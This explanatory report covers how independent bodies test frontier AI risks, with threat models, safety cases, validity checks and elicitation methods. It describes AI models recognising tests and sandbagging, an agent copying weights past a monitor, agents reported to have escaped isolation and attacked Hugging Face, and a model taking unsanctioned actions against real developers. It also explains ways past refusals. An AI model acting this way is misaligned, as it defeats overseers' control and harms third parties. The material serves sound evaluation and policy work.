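# How independent bodies gather evidence on frontier AI risks that are hard to test

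## Background: who tests frontier AI, and why some risks are hard to test

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capabilities. The same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract. When connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, it can also work through long tasks with little supervision, and is then called an AI agent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the best-known frontier models. Developers, governments and outside researchers test these models before and after release because some of their capabilities are dangerous if misused, and some may be dangerous when a model acts on its own.

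The tests are used to assess safety claims, which are statements about a system's risk that evidence can support or undermine, such as "this model cannot carry out a network attack unaided". "This model is safe" hardly qualifies, because nobody could say which observation would count against it. Testing may not settle even a well-formed claim. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with extra protections after failing to rule out that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind took similar precautions with Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The companies could not rule out the danger, but they also could not prove it was real, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observed in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

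An evaluation is one test or measurement of an AI system. An assessment is a wider judgement of a safety claim, based on evaluations, documents, interviews and other evidence. Both have to distinguish between capability, propensity and safeguards. Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up to do its best. For example, a model given a copy of a company's network might find a flaw and write working code to exploit it. Propensity is what a system tends to do in a given situation. A model told to speed up a slow database on that network might break into a locked server because the passwords there would shorten the job. A safeguard is a filter, refusal, monitor or other protection against misuse. For example, the model might decline when a stranger asks for help attacking the network. A good result on one of the three is weak evidence about the others. A model that refuses every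 criminal request may still have the skill to help, and anyone who finds a wording that gets past the refusal can use that skill.

### The bodies that do the testing

The UK government noted in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that most evaluations of the leading models at the time took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Independent evaluators are organizations outside the developer that test or assess its systems, and they include government bodies and nonprofits.

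The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. Its founding mission was to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI, and its three tasks were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It is a directorate of the British science ministry, not a regulator, and has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Its scope has also changed. The founding paper included biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first subjects for testing, while the risks listed in the institute's *Our Research Agenda* are cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. AISI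 gives its findings to developers, who use them to strengthen safeguards, and to national security agencies, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In October 2026 ministers promised the institute another £120 million, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The founders' paper ruled out designating any system "safe" and disclaimed responsibility for release decisions. After about a year of testing, AISI's staff explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was "too nascent" for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. An evaluation could instead provide a snapshot of one system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. In a letter briefing the prime minister in November 2026, AISI wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques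 would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. That warning is about safety techniques rather than tests, but certifying a system as safe would require confidence in both.

The American counterpart has had three names. It was founded under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most of its published evaluations. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with an executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The centre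 makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems, for instance for hidden backdoors. Its mandate includes guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which is somewhat at odds with its role in testing their models. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI has, and lacks a permanent leader. It also says the centre stopped publishing its research, although in October the centre and two security agencies issued guidance on AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

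The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024 to oversee general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It therefore enforces the law as well as doing technical work, unlike its British and American counterparts.

These government bodies meet in an international network. Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Within a single year, the British institute, the American one and the network had all dropped the word "safety" from their names. In 2026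 the members met in Seoul, at about the time they completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose a test that fits the question, keep results comparable and bring out a model's real ability, and what records to keep, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Among the nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022. It grew out of the evaluation work of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and announced in September 2023 that it would become independent. Business Standard reports that METR has around 35 staff and recently received about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. Barnes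 has said that METR is limited by talent, not money. Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, focuses on whether models deceive people by concealing what they are doing from users and overseers or by deliberately doing badly on tests.

### Why some risks resist testing

Evaluators are not allowed to stage some harms, even as a test. To observe directly whether a model could help a terrorist release a pathogen, they would have to help someone release one. They therefore use a proxy, a safe, measurable task that stands in for the harmful one. For example, they might have the model troubleshoot a virology protocol, which some models could do at expert level by 2025. But someone with a working protocol would still need to get and handle the materials to make a weapon, and a high score on the proxy doesn't show whether they could. AISI's staff accept that each proxy needs its own validation,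 with evidence and help from specialists in the field.

Other harms are so rare that a small test will probably miss them. Suppose an agent does something destructive once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 300 tasks would miss the behaviour about 97 times out of 100, yet if users gave the agent a million tasks a day, it would happen about a hundred times daily. A clean result from a small test is therefore weak evidence of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review guided by more than 100 experts, makes the same point about red teaming, in which people search for a system's weaknesses by playing the adversary. Red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or few resources (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Red teaming also takes so much labour that AISI usually runs each scenario only once.

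Misuse is hard to test because attackers adapt. A model may refuse a thousand versions of a harmful request in testing and still comply with one its developer didn't try. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have got past refusal training by putting the request in the past tense, and that safeguards can also fail in languages that were uncommon in the training data. A beginner and a professional hacker will also get quite different help from the same system, so an evaluator needs a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and with what resources. AISI suggests representing beginners with prompts taken from recordings of inexperienced users. To test what professionals could do, it pairs cyber specialists with AI specialists and lets them push the model as far as they can.

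AI systems can also change faster than evaluators can test them. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI assessed it. According to NIST, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, so the assessment described the company's newest model for two months at most. AISI's deepest tests alone take several weeks. A system can change even when its model keeps the same name. The developer may add web search or let customers train the model further, and outsiders may write better software for running it as an agent. AISI's staff treat each of these changes as a possible reason to test again. Tests also become less useful once most models score near the top, because evaluators can no longer use the scores to tell them apart.

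Finally, a system may behave differently when someone is testing it. By 2025, laboratory studies and developers' own evaluations had shown that some models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness, and deliberately underperforming on one is called sandbagging. In one of AISI's tests, an agent has a legitimate task to do, and the testers check whether it can at the same time copy out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) without a second model noticing. If the agent fails, it may lack the skill or it may have noticed that the servers are fake, and the testers cannot tell which from the score alone.

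### The gap between test results and the world

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release often fail to predict what a system does in use. This makes the tests' validity, or how well their results support the conclusions people draw from them, doubtful. Bengio and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. First, many benchmarks, which are standardised tests with a fixed set of tasks, do not accurately measure the capability they are meant to measure. On multiple-choice questions, for example, a model can find the right answer by a shortcut. Second, performance on a benchmark does not reliably carry over to real use. Third, nobody can foresee all the ways people will use a general-purpose system or all the ways it will fail them.

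The second ground has the most telling evidence. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

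Both studies deal with everyday failures, and researchers could see the gap only because such failures leave plenty of data. Nobody has a comparable record for an engineered pandemic or a large attack on infrastructure, so there is no evidence to show whether the gap is wider or narrower for those risks. Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold before a system goes into service. Bengio and colleagues find that computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance for AI.

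### Kinds of evidence, from indirect to direct

The least direct evidence comes from question sets. DualChem, which the company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISSI, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models also answered most of the questions they themselves had rated as potentially dual-use. Question sets are quick and easy to repeat, and Scale kept its questions private so that no model could have trained on them. But answering a chemistry question correctly is still some way from making the substance, and AISI's staff warn against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

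Agent tasks are more realistic, because the model has to do something rather than just describe it. The evaluator gives the model a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control software that lets it carry out a task. AISI relies heavily on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must find a piece of data that the testers have hidden in a target computer system. A program can score these challenges by checking whether the agent found the data. Such tasks are usually narrower than real attacks, which are long.

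For that reason evaluators also build simulated environments. A cyber range imitates a whole company network or an industrial control system, and the agent has to chain many steps together. AISI's staff have built mock websites and networks for 50 tasks that test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. The weight-copying test above is one of them. A simulation can show that an agent completes an attack from start to finish, but it cannot include every defender, fault and accident of a real network. The more artificial it looks, the more easily a model may recognise it as a simulation.

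Human trials measure uplift, the extra success people achieve with AI help compared with the same or similar people without it. One group attempts a task with an AI system, while another attempts it with, say, only an internet search. These trials can show whether beginners benefit from a model's expert answers, which no question set can show. However, the task still has to be a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one, and the trials are slow and difficult to design. AISI therefore tests in tiers. It starts with automated tests, follows up surprising or worrying results with manual testing, and takes the most serious cases on to full expert red teaming and sometimes a human trial. The weak point is that an automated test may miss a danger, in which case no one runs the more thorough tests. AISI says it is an open question how often this happens.

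A developer's internal records provide direct evidence about the system and the company, rather than evidence from a stand-in. Developers know which data they used, which safety problems came up in training and how a model did on unpublished tests. The leading companies also have in-house systems that are more capable than anything on sale. In 2026 METR carried out a risk assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined, among other things, whether AI agents could operate in ways their developers did not intend, a question that tests of public models could not have answered.

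Real incidents provide the most direct evidence of risk, but they come too late to prevent the harm involved. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for several days. Hundreds of agents eventually joined in. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, investigated the incident together. It showed, without the need for a simulation, that agents can coordinate an attack on a real company. But a single case isn't enough to estimate how often such attacks will happen, and Bengio and colleagues find that there is too little incident reporting to work out a rate.

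## Turn a feared harm into a claim that tests can support

Testing the claim that a model cannot carry out a serious network attack unaided requires first defining "serious" and "unaided". *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to get from a general worry about hacking to specific test results. Its worked example is a model that helps a person with little security training. It leaves attacks by an AI system acting alone to further research, but most of its steps also apply to such attacks.

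### Name the harm and write the threat model

The evaluator first defines the harm. In the example, "serious" could mean the attacker takes control of a medium-sized company's servers and copies its customer records. "Unaided" could mean a person names the target, starts the agent and gives no further help. The claim should also state which tools the model has, how much computing it may use and whether its safeguards are on. They should be off here, because otherwise a refusal could look like a lack of skill. Without these details, a developer could explain away almost any bad result by saying the attack wasn't serious or the agent had help.

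The next step is the threat model, which Goemans and colleagues build from an attacker, a method and a target. Their attackers fall into seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. The main example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The worry is that a model could let this person work as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years in the field. In the version where an AI agent works without human help, the agent is the attacker, and the person who starts it needs only a motive and a budget.

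Nobody can test every combination of attacker, method and target. Goemans and colleagues want developers to cover at least the ones that take the least skill. If a model can't manage those, they reason, it is unlikely to be dangerous with the others. This reasoning works better for people than for AI systems, which can be good at things people find hard and bad at things people find easy. An agent might get stuck on a login page and still find a flaw in a large codebase. So it makes sense to also include at least one difficult attack that suits a model's strengths.

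Some attacks will be missing from the list because nobody has thought of them. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety argument and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They concede that harm could occur before monitoring catches it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If anyone can download the model, withdrawing it won't work. Even foreseeable attacks are hard to list. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

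### Find the steps that matter and choose proxy tasks

An attack on a company network might have six steps. The attacker maps the network, finds a flaw, writes code to exploit it, gains wider access, reaches the servers that hold the records and copies the data out. For each step, the evaluator asks what an attacker could already do without the model. Free software can already map a network, so a model that does this well adds little. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) use the term "marginal risk" for the danger a model adds beyond existing technologies such as search engines.

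Some made-up numbers show why the hardest step deserves the most attention. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at each of five steps but only 2% of the time at writing the exploit. If the steps are independent, the whole attack works about 1.2% of the time. If a person supplies the exploit, the figure rises to 59%. If the agent instead can make 50 independent attempts at the exploit without getting caught, it rises to about 38%. The threat model should therefore state how many attempts the attacker can make. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly notes that a low success rate may still matter if the attacker has the resources to keep trying.

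The evaluator then chooses proxy tasks for the steps that matter. Goemans and colleagues use two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. They count a proxy as adequate only if failing it implies that the threat model is of no concern, which is a demanding standard. To link scores to real skill, they suggest asking experts or having people from different tiers try the tasks with only an internet search. If apprentices typically solve 40% of the challenges, for example, a model that scores 40% does about as well on them as a typical apprentice. But volunteers in a study don't have a criminal's motives or constraints, so the baseline may be inaccurate. An evaluator under commercial pressure might also pick tasks the model does badly on, and Goemans and colleagues recommend outside review of the choice.

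To test the claim that an agent can carry out the attack unaided, the evaluator also needs to run the whole attack in a cyber range, because an agent that can complete each step separately might still lose track of the plan between steps.

### Decide beforehand what would change the decision

Before running any tests, the evaluator and the developer write down which result will lead to which decision. Otherwise, the developer could wait to see the scores and then set the threshold just above them. The table gives one possible rule for the example, with illustrative numbers.

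| Result of 20 runs on a simulated company network | What it means for the claim | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completes the attack at least once, and a reviewer confirms that it didn't cheat | The claim is false | Add stronger protections before release |
| The agent never completes the attack but writes a working exploit at least once | The claim is in doubt | Add stronger protections, or test again with more computing and a better harness |
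| The agent never writes a working exploit and scores below apprentices on the separate challenges | The claim holds for this harness and budget | Release with ordinary protections and test again after any major change |

The middle row is the most important to settle in advance because a developer and an evaluator are most likely to disagree about it afterwards.

Goemans and colleagues don't express the acceptable level of risk as a number, because they think nobody can yet reliably measure frontier AI risk against a numerical limit. They also leave the choice of level to others, since it means weighing a system's benefits against its dangers. They do recommend setting capability thresholds conservatively, because a real attacker may have better tools than the evaluator.

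### Connect the claim to the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

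The network example uses an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as an argument that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Goemans and colleagues chose this kind because it is the simplest. If a model does have the dangerous ability, its developer has to argue instead that safeguards will contain it or that it will reliably behave well.

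Goemans and colleagues set out their safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. Their top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They split this into claims about novel and known attacks, then split the known attacks into threat models, one of which could be the unaided network attack. The claim "the agent cannot do this to a real company" is still too broad to test, so the next step is to replace it with a claim about the proxy, "the agent did not complete the attack on the simulated network", which logs and scores can support directly.

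Each step down the chain depends on an assumption. The list of threat models must cover the serious attacks, the simulated network must resemble real ones, and the testers must have drawn out what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues write these assumptions into the diagram as separate claims. They also add "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence. For example, a state might have a private database of software flaws that the testers never saw.

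This makes it easier for a critic to say exactly where the argument is weak, but it doesn't make the argument strong. Goemans and colleagues say that their template does not guarantee safety. They also treat each claim as either true or false, although evaluators are usually only partly confident in a claim. If an argument depends on five claims and an evaluator is 90% sure of each, the probability that all five are true is only 59%, assuming the doubts are independent. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims in future work. Many of those probabilities would be expert guesses, but they would at least show how quickly small doubts add up.

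### Check three kinds of validity

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, distinguish three ways in which a test can fail to support a safety claim.

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure. Suppose an agent finds the hidden data in a capture-the-flag challenge but submits it in the wrong format, and the scoring program marks this as a failure. The low score then reflects how the agent handles formats, but the evaluator wrongly concludes that it can't hack. A score can also overstate an agent's hacking ability if the agent has seen the solution online. Questionnaires have a similar weakness. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that a model's answers about a hypothetical situation may not match what an agent would do in it.

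A test has ecological validity if its setting is close enough to real use. The simulated network might have up-to-date software and strong passwords, while many real companies have neither. An agent that fails in the simulation could then succeed against an actual company. A test that is harder than reality can therefore lead evaluators to accept a false inability claim. The claim is stronger if the agent fails even when the test is easier than reality.

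Inference validity means that the conclusion follows from the result. If an agent fails to complete an attack in twenty runs, the result shows only that it failed in those runs, with that harness and budget. It does not show that the model cannot complete the attack, and it is even weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the same model might be dangerous in biology or might help a skilled hacker who does the hard step himself.

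Published benchmarks often have weak construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what was intended, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

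These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers each coded the same sample of 46 papers and agreed only moderately. The review covers conference papers rather than the private tests that government institutes run, which could be better or worse, but its advice applies to both. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability precisely, testing its parts separately, removing unrelated difficulties such as strict answer formats, and choosing tasks that represent the whole range. They give the example of a maths exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A good score on it doesn't predict how a model will do with large numbers. Hacking challenges written for teaching could mislead in the same way.

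*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks that the designers had already defined, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues counted by hand and caution that their figures show trends rather than exact values.

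They make ten recommendations for benchmark designers. Three concern coverage. Designers should list the risks they leave out, search for failures they didn't anticipate, and include known weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Three more concern the size of the risk. Designers should relate failure rates to how often the situation arises in real use, justify their severity scales, and report uncertainty with a safety margin. The other four concern measurement. Designers should define each harm and say whose values they used, record exact versions of models and prompts, draw test cases from real use, and keep revising the benchmark with the people it affects.

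Yu and colleagues show how real use affects risk estimates, using Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, as an example. In one benchmark, the model refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. The hateful requests were also more common in a collection of real conversations. Yu and colleagues multiplied the rate of non-refusal by how common each type of request was, and estimated about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate. This assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts.

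The method suits everyday harms better than it suits the network attack. Requests to break into a company may be very rare, but that doesn't prevent an attack, because a determined attacker will send as many as he needs. For the network claim, the more useful recommendations are to list the attacks left out and to add a safety margin.

### Treat successes and failures differently

If the agent breaks into the simulated network in one of 20 runs, and a reviewer confirms that it didn't cheat, the evaluator knows that the model can do it under those conditions. The 19 failures show only that the agent is unreliable. If all 20 runs fail, the evaluator knows much less. The model may lack the ability, but it's also possible that the tasks were unrepresentative, the harness was poor, the budget was too small or the model held back.

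Before concluding that a model cannot do something it failed to do in a test, the evaluator has to rule out each of these explanations, and the available evidence suggests that none is far-fetched. When AISI raised the budget in its cyber range tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the highest budget. A model that fails at 10 million tokens may therefore succeed at 100 million. OpenAI recommends calling a score a lower bound when performance is still improving at the highest budget tested.

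In 2024, Goemans and colleagues judged that the models of the time were "very unlikely" to be capable of deliberately underperforming on tests. That judgement is out of date, because later evidence shows that some models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. A safety case written now needs evidence about whether the model can deliberately underperform.

The asymmetry also depends on how the claim is worded. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that "the model can do this" remains true of the test conditions even if the model behaves differently in use. A claim that some behaviour stays below a limit is less secure, because it may hold in tests but fail in use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the limit is 10%, so it appears to pass. But if the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. The asymmetry works against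 developers who make claims about safeguards, since one reliable way past a filter disproves "this filter stops expert attackers".

### Decide who has to prove what

Many test results will fall in the middle row of the table, where the evidence neither confirms the danger nor rules it out. The conclusion then depends on who has the burden of proof.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers should hold evidence of risk to a high standard before adopting "highly committal policy". They were writing during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. They worry that major laws could do more harm than good if lawmakers don't understand the risks. In the meantime, they want more research, more transparency and monitoring after release. They also want a blueprint that matches possible findings, such as a particular dangerous capability,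 to policy responses. With such a blueprint, people who disagree about whether a danger will appear could still agree on what to do if it does.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence favours inaction because the evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. They compare calls for more evidence with the tactics that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to delay regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also criticise an article by Bommasani and colleagues for leaving out the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. The article was later updated to note that some affiliations were unlisted.

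The historical comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels can't show how often early warnings turn out to be wrong, because in both cases the danger was real. Casper and colleagues have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on history. They separate rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how they go about it, such as duties to register models, commission outside risk assessments and report incidents. They say that ignorance can be a good reason to delay a ban, but that it is a reason to introduce reporting duties, since those produce the missing evidence. They answer the objection that such duties are a burden by saying that leading developers have already promised to do much of this. They also respond to the objection that reporting leads to stricter rules later, saying that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers.

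The two sides agree more than their titles suggest, since both want more disclosure and monitoring. They disagree mainly about costly measures. Suppose an attack would cost $1 billion, and stronger protections costing $5 million would prevent it. The protections are worth paying for if the chance of the attack is above 0.5%. If the only way to prevent it is to cancel the release, at a cost of $500 million, the chance has to be above 50%. A result in the middle row could easily justify the protections without justifying cancellation. The standard of evidence should therefore depend on the decision, because a single standard would be too strict for some decisions and too lax for others.

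Policymakers also have to decide what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing alongside observed harms. On that view, a successful attack on a simulated network is a reason to act, even if no such attack has succeeded against a real company.

Developers have already taken on part of the burden of proof by setting capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they require stronger protections. Under a precautionary rule, a developer adds the protections when it can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold. Developers followed this rule in 2025 when they released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse. In 2026, OpenAI did the same for hacking, using the High and Critical cyber levels of its safety framework. It tightened protections without waiting for proof that a model had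 reached the relevant level.

This is a sensible response, because proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. But a model's level can be misleading. "Treated as High" may mean that testers saw the dangerous ability, or only that they couldn't exclude it, and an evaluator needs to find out which. The developer also still decides where the threshold lies, which tests count and when the evidence is good enough to rule the danger out. An independent evaluator should ask to see the decision rule and its date, because a rule written after the results came in provides little protection against wishful thinking.

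## Draw out the strongest performance the model can give

A model may fail a test only because the evaluator set the model up badly. Elicitation means drawing out the strongest performance a system can give, and without it a dangerous model can look safe. Suppose a model could break into a company's network in 30% of attempts when given good tools and plenty of computing power. An evaluator who gives it neither may see no successes. If the developer then releases the model with ordinary protections, an attacker with a better setup may be the first to discover what it can do.

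Raising the limit on how many tokens a model can use can greatly improve its measured performance. AISI measures hacking ability partly by the length of the tasks a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long they would take an expert. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the estimate for the best recent models rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task.

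### Choose the harness to fit the claim

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI distinguishes between testing what a model can do at its best, comparing models under equal conditions, and testing safeguards, each of which calls for a different harness.

| Claim | Harness it requires | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this at its best | The strongest setup a capable user could reasonably build, including tools and budget | Can the model take over a company network? |
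| Model A does better than model B | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | Is this year's model a better hacker than last year's? |
| The safeguards hold | Whatever harness the strongest attack within the adversary's means needs | Can an expert get the released product to help with a break-in? |

Readers can easily mistake a result meant for comparing models for the most a model can do. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit on its shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the limit understates what models can do. Anyone who took the 2-hour figure as the most the best models could manage would underestimate them by a factor of seven.

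Testing models under equal conditions can also be unfair. Newer models tend to gain more from extra computing than older ones, so a low limit hides some of their lead. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing models at matched computing budgets over a wide range.

OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding agent. This is a sensible minimum, because many users will use Codex too. But an evaluator who relies entirely on the developer's harness and advice can't tell whether a better setup exists, and attackers can build their own.

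### Set up the tools, the memory and the prompts

To attack a network, an agent needs at least a command line and the programs that hackers use. In AISI's simulations, it works with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with such programs. The harness runs a loop in which the model chooses an action, carries it out and reads the result before choosing the next. Small differences in this loop can greatly affect performance. OpenAI notes that a model may finish a task in a harness that retries failed actions and keeps track of progress, even if it never finishes that task in a simpler one.

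A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and an attack that runs for hours produces far more. Many harnesses therefore use compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better with compaction than without it on the company's own simulated networks. A summary can still leave out something the agent needs later, such as a password, so the evaluator should read some failed runs to see whether the agent lacked the skill or lost the information.

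Evaluators usually have to try several prompts, tools and settings before they find a good combination. If they do this on the tasks used for the final score, they may pick a combination that happens to suit those tasks and overestimate the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five tasks for a first look, 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. An evaluator with a single simulated network can't split it this way but could tune the harness on separate hacking challenges and save the network for the final runs.

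### Remove the refusals

Because a refusal can look like a lack of skill, evaluators have to look for refusals in the transcripts and find a way around them. Sometimes retrying the task is enough. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and modify, occasionally refused tasks, mostly in reverse engineering. AISI retried those tasks until the model complied.

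With other models, evaluators need the developer's help. Many commercial products include classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. In July 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with these classifiers off, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But switching off the classifiers doesn't remove the refusals that a model learned in training. To avoid those, the developer has to supply a version without refusal training, often called a "helpful-only" model.

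Adding or omitting training to produce such a version could also change the model's other abilities, so the evaluator should check that this version does as well as the released model on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. A model without its usual protections also needs stricter containment. In the July tests, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, which even targeted real software developers.

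Testing a model without its safeguards shows how much depends on them, even if the public can't use that version. If the model can't carry out an attack without safeguards, a way past them matters much less. With an open-weight model, attackers can often undo the refusal training themselves, so a version without refusals is close to what they will use. The International Network asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice.

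### A full example: The Last Ones

AISI's best-known elicitation results come from "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with a foothold in the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. This requires exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving from machine to machine and reverse-engineering software. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

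AISI groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and measures progress by how many steps the agent completes. An agent that gets halfway therefore scores higher than one that fails at the start, although neither has stolen the data. The agent learns whether it has completed the whole task but gets no hints about its progress.

AISI gave each of the following models ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished the attack. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in three runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A newer version that AISI received later finished in six of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten.

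The ten runs varied widely around the average of 22 steps. If the three finished runs count as 32 steps each, the other seven averaged only about 18, not far beyond Opus 4.6. The model either stalled partway or finished, and an evaluator who ran it only once would probably have seen it fail. With so few runs, the difference between three and six successes could be due to chance.

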